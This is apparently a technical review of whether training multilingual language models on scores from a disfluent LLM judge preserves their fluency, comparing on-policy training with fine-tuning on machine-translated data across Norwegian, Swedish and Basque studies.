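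Samuel and colleagues' cap on English replies has much the same effect as that additional reward. The cap does not address subtler links between content and phrasing. A policy may write naturally about football but clumsily about tax law, because most of its training text on tax law was translated. Suppose its everyday answers sound natural 95 per cent of the time and its technical ones 80 per cent. If the judge rewards technical detail and the share of technical answers rises from 30 to 70 per cent, the share of natural-sounding answers falls from 90.5 to 84.5 per cent, even though the policy phrases each kind of answer as well as before.

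All these departures depend on the policy, the prompts and the length of training, so the formula alone can't guarantee that a policy will stay fluent. But it does explain why fluency doesn't generally tend to fall toward the judge's level.

### Training on someone else's sentences

Supervised fine-tuning lacks this protection. Its update has the same form as the one above, with an advantage of +1 for every answer, but the answers come from a dataset, which is often machine-translated.

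The difference is largest for phrases that the policy would hardly ever use. Suppose the policy would write "være for salg" once in a thousand opportunities. When it trains on its own answers, the phrase appears about that often, and the score determines whether training makes it more or less likely. When it is fine-tuned on translations, the phrase appears whenever the translation program used it. Each occurrence makes the phrase more likely, and the effect is strongest when the policy gives the phrase the lowest probability. The phrase stops becoming more likely overall only when the policy uses it as often as the program does.

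Preference training on answers from other models has a related weakness. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the policy wrote neither. If both come from the same translation program, the effects of their shared faults may partly cancel. But if the preferred answer comes from a strong multilingual model that writes clumsy Norwegian, the policy becomes more likely to produce that model's phrasing along with its better content.

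*RL's Razor* (2025) separated the effect of training a model on its own answers from the effect of training it on negative examples. It compared four ways of training models on science questions. Two used the model's own answers, one with negative examples and one without. The other two, ordinary fine-tuning and a form of preference training called SimPO, used a fixed set of answers, and only SimPO used negative examples. Both methods that used the model's own answers matched the performance of the other two with a clearly smaller KL distance from the base model, so the difference came from the model having written the answers itself.

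A model that moves a smaller distance should forget less of what it knew, and *RL's Razor* found that distance predicts forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), models trained with GRPO also moved less far than fine-tuned models and lost less performance on other tasks, but the correlation between distance and forgetting across all models and methods was only 0.52. Both studies measured forgetting by performance on other tasks, and neither tested whether the models still phrased things naturally.

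Even when a policy trains only on its own answers, it matters for fluency that the judge gives each answer a single score. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model instead scores each token of the policy's answer, based on the probability the teacher assigns it. A disfluent multilingual teacher would favour the words it would have used itself, and the policy would pick up its phrasing. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found a related effect when the teacher was the policy itself with a correct answer in its prompt. The feedback favoured answers that resembled the one in the prompt over others that were just as correct. In their toy problem, which had two rewarded blocks, the policy trained this way ended up in the one it had slightly favoured at the start, however strong the KL penalty was.

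### How Swedish models lost their idioms

Swedish is close enough to Norwegian to give an idea of how much naturalness a model can lose when it is trained on translated data. In *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly -- and Forgotten Quickly*, Kunz (2026) tested three models before and after fine-tuning on machine-translated instructions. Two had 135 million parameters each. Kunz trained one on Swedish from scratch and the other on Swedish after earlier training in English. The third was an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that AI Sweden had trained further on Swedish, Danish and Norwegian text.

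The tests consist of pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible. One set pairs a Swedish idiom with a plausible variant, such as "rik som ett troll" (rich as a troll) with the troll replaced by a royal child. Another set, taken from a book about bad translations, pairs a literal translation from English with a more natural Swedish sentence. Like Chen and Jumelet in one of their tests, Kunz compared the probabilities that a model gave the two sentences, here averaged over their tokens. Guessing would again give 50 per cent.

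Literal translations tend to be shorter than natural sentences, which distorts the comparison. Kunz therefore relied on pairs of equal length in which annotators agreed that the translation was worse. That left 98 pairs for the small models and 134 for the large one.

| Share of pairs in which the model preferred the better sentence, before → after fine-tuning | 135 million, Swedish only | 135 million, English first | 8 billion |
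|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Swedish against literal translation | 58.2 → 50.0% | 69.4 → 50.0% | 82.1 → 59.7% |
| All idioms | 63.2 → 48.5% | 81.8 → 68.4% | 94.1 → 88.9% |
| Idioms with no English or German counterpart | 62.0 → 40.0% | 77.0 → 59.0% | 92.0 → 84.0% |
| Correct against incorrect choice of word | 77.2 → 72.6% | 85.6 → 80.6% | 90.2 → 87.5% |
| Grammatical against ungrammatical | 90.0 → 86.4% | 95.8 → 93.9% | 98.6 → 98.2% |

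Both small models lost all their preference for natural Swedish over literal translation. The large model kept some of it, but its correct choices fell from 110 to 80 out of 134. Its grammar hardly changed, so a team that tested only for grammatical errors would not have noticed the decline.

Performance on the idiomatic tests also fell quickly. Pretraining the small models on 25 billion tokens of Swedish took about 720 hours on a single graphics processor. Fine-tuning them took 12 hours, in one pass through 456,780 translated conversations, and Kunz's curves show performance falling early in that pass. Kunz had used a capable model for the translations, with instructions to write natural, idiomatic Swedish, and a check of 20 conversations found little obvious translationese.

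Translation may not be the only cause. Kunz suspects that the formal, technical style of the instructions also made idiomatic phrasing less likely. Kunz did not train a comparison model on instructions written by Swedes or on a model's own answers. The tests measure preferences between isolated sentences, and no one rated the answers the models wrote. Samuel and colleagues compared fine-tuning on translations with training on scores, starting from the same base model, and had native Norwegian speakers rate the answers.

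### The base model must already write well

A neutral judge leaves the odds between two phrasings unchanged, so it preserves bad habits as well as good ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if the starting model gives a phrasing a probability of zero, the formula for π* does too, whatever the phrasing's score. Language models rarely assign an exact zero, but a very small probability has nearly the same effect. If the policy would use a fluent phrasing once in a thousand times, the phrasing has less than a 1 per cent chance of appearing in any of eight answers to a prompt. When it does appear, a judge that looks only at content gives it no advantage over the clumsy version. Samuel and colleagues also conclude from their outputs during training that the policy keeps the fluency it has but cannot suddenly learn more, at least as long as nothing in the reward measures fluency.

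The policy therefore has to get its fluency from pretraining, and idiomatic phrasing comes late there. Kunz's small model with English pretraining reached 95 per cent of its final accuracy on grammar after 1,300 training steps and on idioms after 11,600. In the large model, the preference for natural Swedish over literal translation developed last of all the tested skills. Even at the end of pretraining, this model preferred "jag njuter av att rita", a word-for-word rendering of "I enjoy drawing", to the more natural "jag tycker om att rita". It also chose "gömda kostnader" for "hidden costs", where Swedes say "dolda kostnader". *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* found that smaller Swedish and multilingual models often preferred the literal version even when they had not seen the English original.

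Removing such phrasings from a model's output requires more native text in pretraining or a reward that measures how natural the language is.

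## What native speakers preferred in the trained models

If training on scores leaves a policy's habits mostly unchanged, a policy that writes natural Norwegian should keep doing so even when the judge writes Norwegian poorly. Fine-tuning the same policy on machine-translated answers should make its Norwegian worse. Samuel and colleagues trained one model each way and had native speakers compare the results.

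### Three models with a common ancestor

All the models in the comparison were built from the base version of Mistral Nemo, a multilingual model with 12 billion parameters. Researchers in Oslo had already produced NorMistral 11B by training it further on Norwegian text. Samuel and colleagues then taught NorMistral to answer questions by training it on one pass through LIMA, a set of 1,000 English conversations. This took only 31 training steps.

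From there they trained two models on No Robots, a collection of about 9,500 prompts with answers that people wrote in English. Tower-Plus, a translation model with about 72 billion parameters, translated the collection into Norwegian. The on-policy model wrote its own answers to the translated prompts and learned from the judge's scores. The judge used the original English answers as a reference. The SFT model learned to imitate the translated answers in three passes through the data. Samuel and colleagues matched the number of training samples, counting each prompt as one sample. But the on-policy model wrote eight answers to each prompt, so it learned from eight times as many answers.

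The judge was Mistral Nemo Instruct, Mistral's own chat version of the model, which was also one of the models compared. Samuel and colleagues knew that larger models would judge better, but they chose this one because it has the same origin as the policy and writes worse Norwegian, so the policy could hardly have learned its fluency from the judge. Mistral Nemo Instruct is also an example of the usual multilingual post-training, which concentrates on English, though Mistral has not published the details of how it post-trained the model.

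### How the annotators compared the answers

The test prompts came from a Norwegian dataset of questions written by native speakers. Samuel and colleagues selected the 100 prompts with the longest reference answers, because a very short reply gives a reader little to judge. Each model answered each prompt once, which gave three pairs per prompt and 300 in all.

The raters were five paid master's students in language technology and computer science, all native speakers of Norwegian. They read the guidelines, practised on ten examples and discussed their disagreements in a seminar. Each then rated all 300 pairs in random order, which took 15 to 20 hours. For each pair, they chose the more fluent answer or marked the two as equally fluent. Under the guidelines, even small differences counted.

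The model that more annotators preferred received one point for the pair, however small the margin, and in a tie each model received half a point. For example, if three annotators preferred the on-policy answer, one preferred the SFT answer and one called them equal, the on-policy model got the whole point.

The on-policy model won 67.5 per cent of the points against the SFT model and 91.8 per cent against Mistral Nemo, the judge. A judge can therefore train a policy that writes much better Norwegian than the judge does. But most of the policy's lead over the judge must come from NorMistral's Norwegian pretraining, since the SFT model had the same pretraining and won 87.5 per cent against Mistral Nemo. The on-policy model's result against the SFT model shows the effect of the training method.

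That lead is clear but moderate. The annotators judged the on-policy and SFT models equally fluent in 33 of the 100 pairs, although they were told to look for small differences. The on-policy model's rate of 67.5 per cent therefore means 51 wins and 16 losses. It won three quarters of the pairs that had a winner, but the SFT answer was at least as fluent in almost half of all pairs. With 100 prompts, chance could move the rate by about seven points either way, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the lead. The comparison used only one model for each method, so another training run might give a somewhat different figure.

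Samuel and colleagues attribute most of the difference to occasional traces of translation in the SFT answers. They show how successive checkpoints responded when asked to describe Eurovision. After one pass through the translated data, the answer began "Basert på opprinnelsen" (based on its origin), an opening that is more common in English. After two passes, it began with a participle, as in "First held in 1956, Eurovision is ...", which sounds almost ungrammatical in Norwegian. The answer after three passes sounded natural. After four, the model wrote "på en natt i mai", copying the preposition in "on a night in May", where Norwegian has just "en natt i mai". One prompt can't show a trend, but this one shows that a single phrase can reveal the influence of translation in an otherwise well-written answer.

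Some of Mistral Nemo's heavy losses may come from answering in Danish rather than from bad Norwegian. Under the guidelines, annotators had to count an answer as less fluent if any part of it was in another language, and Mistral Nemo answered the Eurovision request in Danish. That was reasonable, because "Beskriv Eurovision" is the same in Danish and Norwegian. Samuel and colleagues don't report how often this happened among the 100 test prompts. Any Danish answers would have made Mistral Nemo, the judge, look less fluent in Norwegian than it is.

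But its Norwegian does contain errors. In an answer about nineteenth-century literature, it wrote "deres intime og personlige tonen" (their intimate and personal tone), where the definite ending on "tonen" is wrong after the possessive "deres". It also wrote "reise litteratur" (travel literature) as two words instead of one. The same answer credited Ibsen with a book of letters called "Fante-Breve", which he did not write. An annotator following the guidelines would have marked the answer down for the grammar and ignored the invented book.

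### An automatic measure of fluency

Rating three models took 75 to 100 hours of work, too much to repeat for every variation of the method. Samuel and colleagues therefore built a fluency scorer. They built it like a reward model that only gives scores, starting from NorMistral 11B, and trained it on pairs of better and worse texts. For each pair, training minimised

−log σ(r_better − r_worse)

where r is the score and σ the function from the Bradley-Terry model. If the better text leads by one point, this loss is 0.31. It rises to 0.69 when the scores are equal and to 1.31 when the worse text leads by one point.

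The researchers built the pairs in two ways. To teach the scorer grammar, they used sentences with mistakes and their corrected versions from a corpus of essays by people learning Norwegian. For translationese and word choice, they took clean Norwegian sentences from reviews and a collection of grammatically analysed texts, then translated each one into English with one program and back into Norwegian with another. They treated the original as the better text and the round-trip version as the worse one.

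When the annotators agreed that one answer was more fluent, the scorer ranked that answer higher 85.5 per cent of the time. Individual annotators agreed with the consensus 83.2 per cent of the time, excluding ties, so the scorer did about as well as a single native speaker. The annotators' disagreements also show how much native speakers differ in what they find fluent.

For each model, the researchers averaged the scores of 16 sampled answers. The averages were 2.47 for the on-policy model, 1.94 for the SFT model and 0.76 for Mistral Nemo. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the differences between these averages into a rough prediction of how often each model should win.

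| Comparison | Win rate with native speakers | Prediction from average scores |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy over SFT on translations | 67.5% | 63% |
| On-policy over Mistral Nemo | 91.8% | 85% |
| SFT on translations over Mistral Nemo | 87.5% | 76% |

The order is the same, but the predicted margins are smaller, perhaps partly because a majority vote of five people produces more lopsided results than a single reader would.

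Samuel and colleagues use the function σ to report most results as percentages. On that scale the models score 92.2, 85.7 and 65.3. A score of 92.2 doesn't mean that 92.2 per cent of the text is fluent. A difference of a point or two is weak evidence. Mistral Nemo scores 65.3 here but 67.0 later in the paper, where the researchers compare eight judges.

The scorer and the policy share a base model, NorMistral, so the scorer might give high scores to phrasing that NorMistral is likely to produce. This would favor a policy that stays close to NorMistral. The scorer's agreement with the annotators makes a large bias of this kind unlikely, but most of the annotators' clear preferences probably came from pairs with Mistral Nemo, where the difference is easy to notice. Samuel and colleagues give no separate figure for pairs between the on-policy and SFT models, where such a bias would matter most.

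### How much translated data it takes

The result might have depended on one translation program, so Samuel and colleagues translated No Robots with four others and fine-tuned a model on each version.

| Translation model | Parameters | Fluency score after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Tower-Plus | 72.7 billion | 85.7 |
| MADLAD-400 | 10.7 billion | 82.4 |
| NLLB-200 | 3.3 billion | 75.5 |
| Seed-X | 7.5 billion | 73.4 |
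| OPUS | 0.1 billion | 68.2 |

Models trained on better translations were clearly more fluent, so how much fluency a model loses through imitation depends on what it imitates. The SFT model that the native speakers rated was trained on the best of the five translations and still scored 6.5 points below the on-policy model. An even better translator might narrow the gap further, but Kunz's Swedish models became much worse at idiomatic Swedish even though the translations they were trained on came from a capable model.

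The low score for OPUS calls for some caution because the researchers trained the scorer on round-trip translations from programs in the OPUS family. The scorer may therefore be especially sensitive to OPUS's phrasing. No native speaker rated the models that learned from the other four translators.

Samuel and colleagues also tested a much smaller dose. They varied the first stage, the pass through LIMA, then ran on-policy training from each resulting model and scored the final policies.

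| First stage | Fluency score after on-policy training |
|---|---|
| English conversations, one pass | 94.2 |
| English conversations, two passes | 93.2 |
| English conversations, four passes | 92.8 |
| The same conversations in machine translation, one pass | 91.0 |

The model that the native speakers rated scored 92.2, not 94.2. The 94.2 matches the score of a policy whose judge was the larger Mistral Large, so these runs probably used that judge. Within the table, replacing the English conversations with translations lowered the score by 3.2 points. That is more than the difference between Mistral Nemo's two scores, but the effect is still small, and no person has confirmed it.

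If the effect is real, 31 steps of training on translated conversations had a lasting effect that all the later on-policy training did not remove. We would expect this when the judge gives literal and natural phrasing similar scores. A team that translates even a small starter set to save effort could therefore end up with a less natural model.

In a longer run with Mistral Large as judge, Samuel and colleagues measured fluency every 25 steps. The score began at 87.5, rose to about 93 within 50 steps and stayed there through about 60,000 training samples. It rose early on mostly because the model stopped giving English replies, which receive lower scores.

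The SFT model started from the same point and also soon stopped replying in English. That alone should have raised its score, but the score fell. The researchers infer that its Norwegian had become less natural. This also supports the annotators' judgment, but by comparing each model with its own starting point instead of with another model.

### What the Norwegian comparison leaves open

Native speakers never rated the policy from before it was trained on scores, so their ratings show that the on-policy model ended up more fluent than the SFT model, but not that it lost no fluency. They would have ranked the two models in the same order if the judge had made the policy slightly less natural and the translations had made the SFT model much less natural. The evidence that fluency stayed intact comes from the scorer. English replies lower its score at the start of training, so scoring only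 the Norwegian replies from that stage would give a cleaner baseline. Samuel and colleagues could have missed a small early loss, though the steady score afterwards makes a continuing decline unlikely.

The annotators also did not assess anything other than fluency, so an elegant answer with a false date should have beaten a correct one with a wrong word ending. The researchers measured other qualities with a Norwegian reading test and two benchmarks on rewriting and summarising, with Llama 3.3 70B checking or comparing the answers. The human evaluation therefore supports the claim that a policy can stay fluent when trained with a disfluent judge, but the claim that such a judge also makes the policy more helpful depends on another model's judgments.

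Samuel and colleagues call the on-policy part of their method crucial, but their comparison with SFT changes several things at once. The on-policy model learned from its own answers, received low scores as well as high ones, and saw eight answers to each prompt. The SFT model imitated a single translated answer and never learned what to avoid. A simple control would have been to fine-tune on the highest-scoring of the policy's eight answers. If this model had matched the on-policy model in fluency, the advantage would come from training on the model's own sentences, and other teams could use a simpler method. *RL's Razor* made a comparison of this kind but did not measure fluency.

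If someone collected enough answers by Norwegian writers, a model that imitated those answers would be another useful comparison. The differences between translators suggest that it would do better than any of the SFT models.

Using long answers probably affected the size of the lead. If a model uses a translated phrase once every few paragraphs, readers are more likely to notice one in a long answer than in two sentences. In everyday chat with short replies, more comparisons might end in ties.

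Norwegian should also be relatively easy to read for a judge that learned mostly from English, because the two languages share much of their word order and vocabulary. In a language further from English, the judge might misread more answers. Translation programs might also make more mistakes, so the on-policy method could keep its lead even if both methods gave worse results. Many languages also lack a base model as fluent as NorMistral.

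Samuel and colleagues have published their annotations, scorer and training code, so another group could repeat the comparison or add the missing controls. No independent replication seems to have appeared yet.

### Basque speakers vote on content and language

Basque is a harder case than Norwegian because it has no known relatives. Corral, Sarasua and Saralegi (2024), in *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages*, trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on Basque text, then on machine-translated instructions (including No Robots) and preference data. The paper reports that the two stages with translated data raised the model's instruction-following score by 24 points.

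Corral and colleagues had a native speaker mark answers to 100 instructions as correct, partially correct or wrong. A clumsy answer counted as correct if it did what the user asked and contained no false statements. The study therefore measured correctness, which the Norwegian annotators had to ignore, rather than the fluency they assessed. Its result shows that translated data can make a model considerably more useful, whatever its effect on the phrasing.

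Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, had people assess both. For 14 days they ran a public website where Basque speakers could type a request, read answers from two models and vote. About 1,680 people cast 12,890 votes. They chose the better answer once for content and once for the quality of the Basque, and gave an overall verdict if the two choices conflicted. Anyone who knew Basque could take part, but most participants had a high or native level. The organisers' prizes for activity attracted some dishonest voters, whom the organisers identified and banned.

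The website offered 21 models. Eighteen were versions of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, each trained on different data. The other three were a version with 70 billion parameters and two commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The English instructions and answers came from Llama 3.1's chat version. Sainz and colleagues translated the English instructions into Basque using a version of Llama they had trained on Basque text. Some models trained on the English set, some on the translations and some on both. Most also trained on ordinary Basque text, either before the instructions or alongside them.

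The researchers turned the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, setting the average at 1,000. The table shows the models that had seen Basque text.

| Starting model and Basque text | Language: English / translated / both | Content: English / translated / both |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, text alongside | 1027 / 1002 / 1019 | 1004 / 985 / 1026 |
| Base model, text beforehand | 1014 / 991 / 1008 | 1000 / 990 / 1008 |
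| Base model, text beforehand and alongside | 1026 / 994 / 1021 | 989 / 984 / 1019 |
| Chat model, text alongside | 1036 / 1034 / 1038 | 1031 / 1045 / 1047 |

For all three versions that started from a base model, voters preferred the Basque the model wrote after training on English answers to the Basque it wrote after training on translated Basque answers. The lead was 23 to 32 points, and the 90 per cent intervals around the scores do not overlap. A model can therefore learn to answer people in Basque without imitating any Basque answers. This agrees with the Norwegian result on translated data and extends it to Basque, which is unrelated to English.

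The effect is small, however. By the paper's formula, a 25-point lead means winning about 52 per cent of votes, excluding ties. The effect also disappears with the chat model, where the language scores for English and translated answers differ by only two points. Sainz and colleagues translated with a model trained on a great deal of Basque, and a check of a small sample found the translations generally good. Good translations may have limited the harm, but they don't explain why the chat model was unaffected.

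Training on ordinary Basque text mattered more. The base model's language score was 925 when it learned only from translated instructions and 1002 when it also trained on Basque text. For the chat model, the scores were 943 and 1034. In the Norwegian study, both versions of NorMistral were also far ahead of a model without NorMistral's additional Norwegian pretraining.

Adding translated answers to the English ones raised the content score in all four rows, by 8 to 30 points. In the three rows that started from a base model, it also lowered the language score by 5 to 8 points, although differences that small could be chance. A team that looked only at overall preference would probably add the translations and accept slightly less natural Basque. Training on scores might avoid this trade-off, because it can reward better content without giving the model translated answers to imitate.

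The study by Sainz and colleagues supports the case against translated answers. But they trained no model on scores or preferences, so we cannot tell from the native speakers' votes whether a judge with poor Basque would preserve or damage a policy's fluency.

Native speakers seldom assess fluency directly in evaluations of low-resource languages. Samuel and colleagues mention a project in which people rated fluency only after a program had translated the answers back into English. This check can miss wrong word endings and unidiomatic phrases, since the program may correct them. They also cite work that included fluency in a general prompt for an LLM judge without checking whether its verdicts were accurate.

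In the Tibetan experiment, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to compare headlines and translations, and hid which model had written each one. This prevents bias toward a named model, but the comparisons could still be unreliable if GPT-5.2 is poor at judging whether Tibetan sounds natural.

The Basque votes could help with this problem because Sainz and colleagues released the requests, the answers and the separate verdicts on content and language. Another team could show the same pairs to an LLM judge and count how often it agrees with Basque speakers on content and how often on language. A judge that agreed with them on content but not on language would fit the assumption behind training with a disfluent judge.

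## How the choice of judge affected the trained model

The Norwegian annotators rated only one policy trained on scores, and those scores all came from Mistral Nemo. Another judge might have damaged the policy's Norwegian more. Samuel and colleagues therefore repeated the training with seven other judges from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families and measured each policy with their fluency scorer.

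### Eight judges and eight policies

The table lists the judges from the least to the most fluent. The reading score is the percentage of questions about Norwegian texts that the judge answered correctly. The writing score is the percentage of comparisons the judge won against Llama 3.1 8B on rewriting and summarising tasks, so Llama 3.1 8B's own score is 50 by definition.

| Judge | Judge's fluency | Fluency of the trained policy | Judge's reading | Judge's writing tasks |
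|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 39.0 | 93.1 | 89.6 | 43.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 43.2 | 93.9 | 91.7 | 59.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 50.7 | 92.9 | 92.0 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 92.9 | 86.4 | 50.0 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 67.0 | 92.2 | 87.5 | 29.7 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 70.9 | 92.1 | 91.3 | 20.2 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 83.4 | 94.2 | 90.0 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2 | 93.5 | 90.7 | 57.7 |

The judges' fluency scores span 45 points, while those of the policies trained with them span 2.1. Qwen 2.5 14B wrote the worst Norwegian of the eight judges, yet its policy was slightly more fluent than the one trained with Mistral Nemo. All eight policies scored at least 6 points higher than the model that had imitated translated answers, which scored 85.7.

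To summarise the relation in one number, Samuel and colleagues used Pearson's correlation coefficient:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² )

Here x is a judge's fluency, y is its policy's fluency, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages over the eight pairs. The coefficient is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and near 0 when there is little or no linear relation. They report 0.067. For the other two columns, they say only that they see no clear relation either. Applying the formula to the table gives the missing coefficients, and a standard approximation gives the range of true correlations compatible with each.

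| Correlation with the policy's fluency | r | 95% interval (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's fluency | 0.07 (reported) | −0.67 to 0.74 |
| Judge's reading | 0.28 (arithmetic) | −0.53 to 0.82 |
| Judge's writing tasks | 0.77 (arithmetic) | 0.14 to 0.96 |

With only eight pairs, the intervals are very wide, so a coefficient of 0.067 doesn't prove that the judge's fluency has no influence. The best-fit straight line rises by 0.13 points between the least and the most fluent judge, with a margin of about 2 points either way. A loss as large as the 6.5 points that separated the on-policy model from the SFT model is therefore very unlikely, but a loss of one or two points would be hard to detect with so few judges.

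Percentages also make the policies look more alike than they are, because the function σ compresses differences near the top of its range. Converted back to raw scores, 94.2 and 92.1 per cent are about 0.33 apart. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the scorer would prefer the most fluent policy's answer to the least fluent policy's about 58 per cent of the time. The same calculation for the most and least fluent judges gives about 89 per cent. Both figures are rough because they come from averages over many answers, but the gap between the judges is still far larger than the gap between the policies.

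### A hint about the judge's writing tasks

The correlation of 0.77 looks more striking, but it is one of three that could be computed from the table. If no relation existed, a single column would produce a coefficient at least this far from zero in about one in forty such experiments. The chance that at least one of three unrelated columns would do so is nearer one in thirteen.

The figure also depends heavily on Mistral Nemo and Mixtral, which have the two lowest writing scores and trained the two least fluent policies. Without them, it drops to 0.32. Of the remaining six judges, Qwen 2.5 72B has the highest writing score, but its policy scores 92.9, the same as the policy trained with Llama 3.1 8B. The policies differ by at most 2.1 points. The table gives one policy per judge, and Samuel and colleagues don't report how much repeated runs with the same judge vary. If they vary by a point,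 much of the pattern could be luck.

Even a real relation would be weak evidence about the judge's command of Norwegian, because the writing score measures how well a model carries out a task. Llama 3.3 70B produced this score by comparing models' answers, and it is also one of the eight judges, so it assessed its own answers too. The correlation between the writing and fluency scores is close to zero across the eight judges (−0.04, arithmetic). Llama 3.3 70B preferred Qwen 2.5 72B's answers to Llama 3.1 8B's in three out of four comparisons, although Qwen's Norwegian scores 12 points lower for fluency. Mixtral's Norwegian is fairly fluent, but it had the lowest writing score.

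One plausible explanation for the hint is that a model that rewrites and summarises well also tells good answers from bad ones more consistently, so the policy trained with it learns from steadier scores. Testing this would require training several policies with each judge and having native speakers rate them. So far, native speakers have rated only the policy trained with Mistral Nemo.

### What the eight judges had in common

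All eight judges read Norwegian well. Their reading scores run from 86.4 to 92.0, so the weakest got about one question in seven wrong and the strongest about one in twelve. Llama 3.3 70B also marked these answers by comparing them with the correct ones, which is much easier than judging an essay. The experiment therefore tests judges that write Norwegian badly, but none that often fail to understand it.

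For smaller languages, such a judge may be the only one available. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, lists judges' poor understanding of these languages as one of the field's critical problems, because it leads them to misjudge answers. It also criticises the common reliance on a single judge. Samuel and colleagues tried eight judges but trained each policy with only one, so their experiment doesn't show whether combining several would help.

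The table also doesn't report how helpful the trained policies were. Samuel and colleagues call Mistral Nemo a poor reward model compared with larger ones, but the table can't show how much its weakness hurt the policy. They suspect that the choice of judge affects other qualities of the answers but not fluency. The eight fluency scores support the claim about fluency. To support the claim about other qualities, they would have to report the eight policies' scores on the writing tasks. They tracked that score during training, but only for the policy with Mistral Large as judge.

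High fluency in a trained policy is not evidence that the judge understood what it was grading. Suppose a judge gave every English reply a 2 and every Norwegian reply a random number from 3 to 10. It would need to recognise Norwegian but not understand it. The policy would soon stop replying in English. Because random scores don't favour any phrasing, the policy's fluency would probably settle near 93 too, at least for a while, but its answers would not become more helpful.

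### How the prompt lightens the judge's task

The eight judges also shared a prompt that reduces how much Norwegian a judge needs, as one of its ten worked examples shows. A user who has received a recipe for pasta carbonara asks why the pan has to be off the heat and what guanciale is. The English reference answer explains that a hot pan would scramble the eggs and that guanciale is cured pork cheek. The Norwegian answer says the same and suggests pancetta as a substitute. The sample verdict gives it 9 out of 10, almost entirely for content: it answers both questions, is accurate, makes a helpful comparison with scrambled eggs and is a suitable length. The verdict's only comments on the language are that the Norwegian is clear and matches the user's.

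A judge could reach this verdict without being able to write the Norwegian answer. It has to recognise that "eggerøre" means scrambled eggs and that "svinekjake" is part of a pig, and the reference answer gives it a good idea of what to expect. Judging without a reference would require knowing what guanciale is as well as reading the Norwegian explanation.

#### An English answer for comparison

*Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly the same arrangement in Bengali, French, German, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu. The question and answer were in the target language, while the reference answer, grading criteria and judge's comments were in English. For each of the 500 prompts in the test set, GPT-4o wrote a reference answer that deserved 5 points and another answer that deserved a set score from 1 to 5. People checked the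 scores and corrected the translations.

The researchers measured agreement with the intended scores using a coefficient that is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Averaged over the six languages, GPT-4o reached 0.64, Llama 3.1 405B 0.62 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.56. After training on machine-translated grading examples, a version of Llama with eight billion parameters reached 0.73 and one with three billion reached 0.71. Small models can evidently learn to grade answers in other languages against an English reference. However, the test favours this method because GPT-4o was given the reference when it wrote the answers to be graded, which probably made them easier to compare with the reference than ordinary answers are.

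In a more realistic test, three native speakers of each language scored answers from ordinary chat models. For the four Indian languages, the paper reports that GPT-4o's scores correlated with the speakers' average at 0.37 in Bengali and 0.61 to 0.67 in Hindi, Telugu and Urdu. So the arrangement often works but can't guarantee good judgement. Doddapaneni and colleagues also found that the judges tended to score generously. This would do little harm in Samuel and colleagues' method, which compares each answer only with others to the same prompt.

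*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a reference helps 11 judges. Four of them were among the eight that trained Norwegian policies: Mistral Nemo, Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen models with 14 and 72 billion parameters. The judges picked the better of two answers, and the researchers measured how often they agreed with people on five datasets. GPT-4o wrote most of the references.

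| What the judge received | Average agreement with people |
|---|---|
| No reference, the researchers' own prompt | 73.7% |
| A reference, with little guidance (two earlier prompts) | 74.0% and 74.8% |
| A reference, with instructions to choose the answer closest to it | 77.7% |
| A reference, with detailed instructions on how to use it | 79.1% |

A reference helped noticeably only when the prompt included instructions for using it. The best prompt required judges to check facts against the reference, work out what made it a good answer and mark down material that went beyond it. This also raised agreement between the judges from 76.6 to 81.4 per cent. If references have a similar effect in Norwegian, they may partly explain why eight such different judges trained such similar policies.

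Giving the judge reference answers also improved the trained models. Shi and colleagues trained two small models to imitate reference answers, then used each model as its own judge in preference training. On two chat benchmarks, the models scored on average 5.3 and 3.6 points higher when they judged with references than without them.

By contrast, *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators* (2025) compared judges in seven languages with and without reference answers and, based on its findings, left references out of its further experiments. The wording of the prompt may explain some of the disagreement. Samuel and colleagues instruct the judge to describe how the reference handles the request before it turns to the Norwegian answer. They also caution it that the reference may be imperfect and is not the only good approach, which is sensible for a poem or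 a letter but makes the comparison looser than Shi and colleagues'. Nobody has trained the Norwegian policy without references, so we can't tell how much of the judges' success depended on them.

#### English reasoning, separate criteria and a single number

The judge reads the Norwegian answer, describes it in English, and then reasons in English. *mR3* found that judges did best with both instructions and reasoning in English. This also helps a disfluent judge because its own bad Norwegian never becomes part of the text it reasons from. But the English description can't correct a misreading. If the judge overlooks an "ikke" (not), its description will state the opposite of what the policy wrote, and it will go on to assess the wrong claim.

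The five criteria then divide the verdict into smaller questions, some of which require very little Norwegian. A judge can detect that four paragraphs are too many for a question about a capital city, since the prompt recommends one or two sentences, or that a user asked for three suggestions and got two. Judging safety and factual accuracy requires understanding the text but depends little on its style. Only the style criterion, which covers tone and readability, requires some feeling for the language.

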